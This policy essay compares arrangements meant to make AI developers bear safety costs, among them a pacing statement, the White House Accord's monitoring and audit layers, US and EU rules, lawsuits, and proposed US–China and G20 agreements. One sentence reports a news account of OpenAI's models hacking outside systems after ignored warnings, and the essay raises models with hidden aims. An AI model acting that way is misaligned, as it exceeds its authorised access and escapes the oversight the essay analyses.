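A year later, many people inside the leading companies said they did want the option of slowing down together. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on July 28, 2026, warns that companies may soon automate AI research and that progress could become too fast for anyone to control the result. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but competitive pressure discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a deliberate slowdown. Clark reprints the full text in *Import AI 467*.

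The statement had 1,134 signatures by the end of the first day, about a quarter of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, later counted about 1,337. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

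The signatories did not agree to slow down or to pay for anything. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later. The statement is good evidence that many developers feel trapped by competition, which Karnofsky doubted, but weak evidence that they would accept a large cost. It is also weak evidence about the people Karnofsky had in mind, since those who welcome the race had no reason to sign.

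Two months later, on September 29, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and a separate internal team should confirm that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should then assess it independently, and a committee of independent directors should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

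Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. It creates no legal duties, and Gan notes that it has no penalties and does not address speed. The signatories agreed that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety.

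The checks are probably cheap. If a company that spends $10 billion a year on AI paid $50 million for auditors and internal reviewers, its AI spending would rise by 0.5%. Delaying a model for months to fix a serious problem that an auditor found would cost much more, but nothing in the Accord would force a company to do that. The Accord's effect therefore depends heavily on whether each board is willing to act on bad news. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. The Accord also leaves out the Chinese developers and Amazon, which makes the best American open-weight model.

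### American governments

The US government has imposed one substantial cost on developers. In June and July 2026, it restricted several of the most advanced models without a new law. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers.

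If the suspension lasted four weeks, Anthropic lost about 8% of a year's sales of those models. A four-week halt to all its work would have equaled an overhead of 17% if the cost of a capability halves every four months, or 8% if it halves every eight. The actual setback was presumably smaller, because the company could continue its research. The episode shows that a government can quickly impose a cost of around 10% on a leading developer and that the developer will survive it. But the restrictions applied to particular models under few public rules, so they did not give every developer the same overhead.

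The administration then moved toward voluntary testing. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes an arrangement, reviewed with four developers in August, that lets them submit a model for government tests up to 30 days before its release. If a developer would otherwise have released the model at once, this delays the release by about as long as the suspension did. If the developer can finish its own tests during the same month, the government tests may add almost no delay.

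California, New York and Illinois have passed laws specifically about the most advanced AI. California's SB 53 covers companies that develop very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. It requires them to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation, including failing to follow their own framework. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements, with fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

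A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's revenue. It would matter little to a company that expected to save 10% of its costs by skipping alignment work, although a public finding that the company had broken its safety promises could hurt it more. Making the frameworks enforceable also gives developers a reason to promise less. California's law can hold Anthropic to its policy, for instance, but it does not prevent the company from making the policy less demanding.

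Five legislators who sponsored these laws don't think the laws are enough. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they called on the leading developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The developers would negotiate the framework together, and third parties could verify compliance. The sponsors wanted government action too, but expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. The statement does not discuss antitrust law, but the companies might need protection from it because they would be competitors agreeing to restrain their own output.

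Congress has not passed a comparable law. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Evaluators would not have needed a license, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this part was not precise enough and that the company would rewrite it.

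Amodei's essay, published at the end of November, goes further. It proposes a federal law requiring risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's. The law would also set speed limits to prevent AI from entirely taking over its own improvement, and provide for controlling the pace of all frontier development. The limits on speed matter most for the overhead because they would let all American developers spend more time on alignment at once, though a foreign developer could still overtake them.

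Trump is unlikely to support a law like that. In early November he said he did not mind guardrails as long as they left the United States ahead of China. But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

### The European Union and the disputed 17%

The EU's AI Act is the broadest AI law in force. It covers anyone who sells AI in the EU, including American and Chinese companies. It has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and for powerful general-purpose models.

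The best-known estimate of this cost is for high-risk uses. In the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*, prepared for the European Commission, Renda and colleagues (2021) estimated how much time a company would need to meet each of five requirements and multiplied that time by the cost of labor.

| Requirement | Estimated cost per system |
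|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Quality of training data | €2,763 |
| Total | €29,277 |

This total is 17% of the cost of a typical system, which the study put at about €170,000. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, then warned that the Act would reduce AI investment by almost 20%.

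Laurer, Renda and Yeung, three researchers from the group that had produced the study, disagreed in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). They explained that the 17% applies only to a company that doesn't already meet any of the requirements. Many companies would test a system's accuracy or keep records anyway. The figure also applies only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to make up 5–15% of AI systems. If 10% are high-risk, the average across all systems is at most 1.7%. The Commission itself estimated that compliance would cost the supplier of a high-risk system €6,000–7,000, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification, or 5–9% altogether.

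Even the full 17% would be a poor estimate of the extra cost of aligned AI. It measures the cost of better data, paperwork and supervision for fairly small systems, and it dates from before ChatGPT. None of the five requirements would show that a model has no hidden aims. Still, politicians in a rich region were willing to pass a law that might add 5–17% to the cost of some AI products.

EU lawmakers delayed the cost through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Supporters of the delay argued that the technical standards companies needed were not yet ready. Companies had also complained about the expense, and because of the postponement, few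 of them have yet had to pay the disputed 17%.

The duties for the most powerful general-purpose models are more relevant to alignment, and they began in August 2025. Developers must test these models for serious risks, work to reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can ask for documents, evaluate models itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

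Such a fine is far larger than California's but smaller than the savings from skipping even modest alignment work. The firm in the earlier example, which spends $80 on unaligned AI to earn $100, would pay $8 a year for a 10% overhead but at most $3 in fines, so it would save money by skipping the work even if the Commission caught it every year. If alignment doubled its costs, skipping the work would save it $80 a year before the fine. The Commission's power to order a model off the European market is a much stronger threat, because losing that market could cost a developer more than it saves in either case. A developer might still prefer to leave Europe if alignment doubled its costs everywhere.

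### Lawsuits

Courts could make developers pay for harm after it occurs. Eight US states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, following Florida's suit in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The states say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases assisted suicide. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says it has built industry-leading protections for young users.

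In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits tried a more ambitious approach, suing five developers in San Francisco under California's laws on unfair business practices and asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) notes that the complaint relies partly on company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity. A victory would impose far more than a doubled cost on the developers, but ordering such a halt would be an extraordinary step for a state court.

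Ordinary damages would have to be very large to justify much alignment work. For a developer that spends $10 billion a year, a 10% overhead would pay for itself only if it cut expected damages by more than $1 billion a year, and a doubled cost only if it cut them by more than $10 billion. Lawsuits can push developers to protect teenagers, but give them little reason to look for aims that are still hidden in a model.

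### International agreements

No existing agreement makes both American and Chinese developers bear the extra cost of safety. The closest thing is a hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced during a Chinese state visit in September 2026. Amodei welcomed it as a step toward further cooperation. The hotline could stop an accident from becoming a military crisis, but it costs developers almost nothing.

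Britain has proposed a broader agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 30, 2026), Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

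The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so such an agreement could cover nearly all the leading developers. Independent checks would also give each country some evidence that the others were complying. But Britain has not proposed a specific limit or penalty, and an agreement that every member can accept may require little more than the leading companies already do. Trump's opposition to robust regulation makes a weak agreement more likely.

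Axios reports that American companies and officials worry that slowing down alone would give China the lead. That worry is a reason to refuse a large safety overhead now, but also to want an agreement under which both countries accept it. Amodei wants safety talks with China while the United States keeps its controls on chip exports. The controls would preserve the lead that gives American developers time for extra caution, although China may be less willing to accept limits from a country that is trying to hold it back.

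The table compares all of these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who it covers | Who can check | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety policies | One company each | Outside reviewers, mostly with the company's cooperation | From about 1% more computing for filters to 20% for monitoring, plus pauses |
| Statement on pacing | Nobody | Nothing to check | None |
| White House Accord | Six American companies | Auditors who report to each company's board | No public figure, probably small |
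| US restrictions in mid-2026 | Particular models from two companies | The government | Several weeks of lost or limited sales |
| US state laws | Large developers doing business in those states | State officials, using published plans and incident reports | Mostly reporting, with fines that are small for these companies |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | Anyone selling in the EU | Regulators | Little yet, with estimates of 5–17% per system |
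| EU rules for powerful models | Anyone selling in the EU | The Commission | Testing and reporting, with no public total |
| Lawsuits | The companies sued | Courts, which can demand documents | Legal fees, with the main cases undecided |
| US–China hotline | Two governments | Each government, for its own incidents | Almost none |
| Manchester Compact | Potentially all G20 members | Independent checks, if members agree | None |

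### Do commitments survive when they become expensive?

The evidence suggests that developers will bear small safety costs. They run filters and monitors that no law specifically requires, and OpenAI accepted about 20% more computing for monitoring at a time when customers could easily switch to a rival. Anthropic also met a nonbinding safety target early. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its weapons filters, almost three months ahead of a target it had been only moderately confident of meeting.

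Companies and regulators have dropped, missed or delayed safety commitments when the cost was large or fell on one company. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause when it expected rivals to carry on. OpenAI did not give its alignment team the computing it had promised, and the EU postponed its most expensive requirements shortly before the first of them took effect. There were other explanations in each case, such as missing technical standards in Europe. But nobody has yet kept a binding commitment that clearly put them at a disadvantage comparable to a doubled cost.

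The strongest evidence against that pattern is Anthropic's decision on November 30, 2026 to pause the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It paused nine months after dropping its formal promise to do so, and when OpenAI was level with it or nearly so. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission, though he doesn't quantify either.

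A pause of a few weeks would set Anthropic's products back about as much as a 10% overhead would, and a pause of four to eight months about as much as a doubled cost. While releases are paused, Anthropic can still sell its existing models and use newer ones for its own research. It can also end the pause whenever it likes. Keeping to the pause will be harder if a rival releases a clearly better model first and Anthropic's customers begin to leave.
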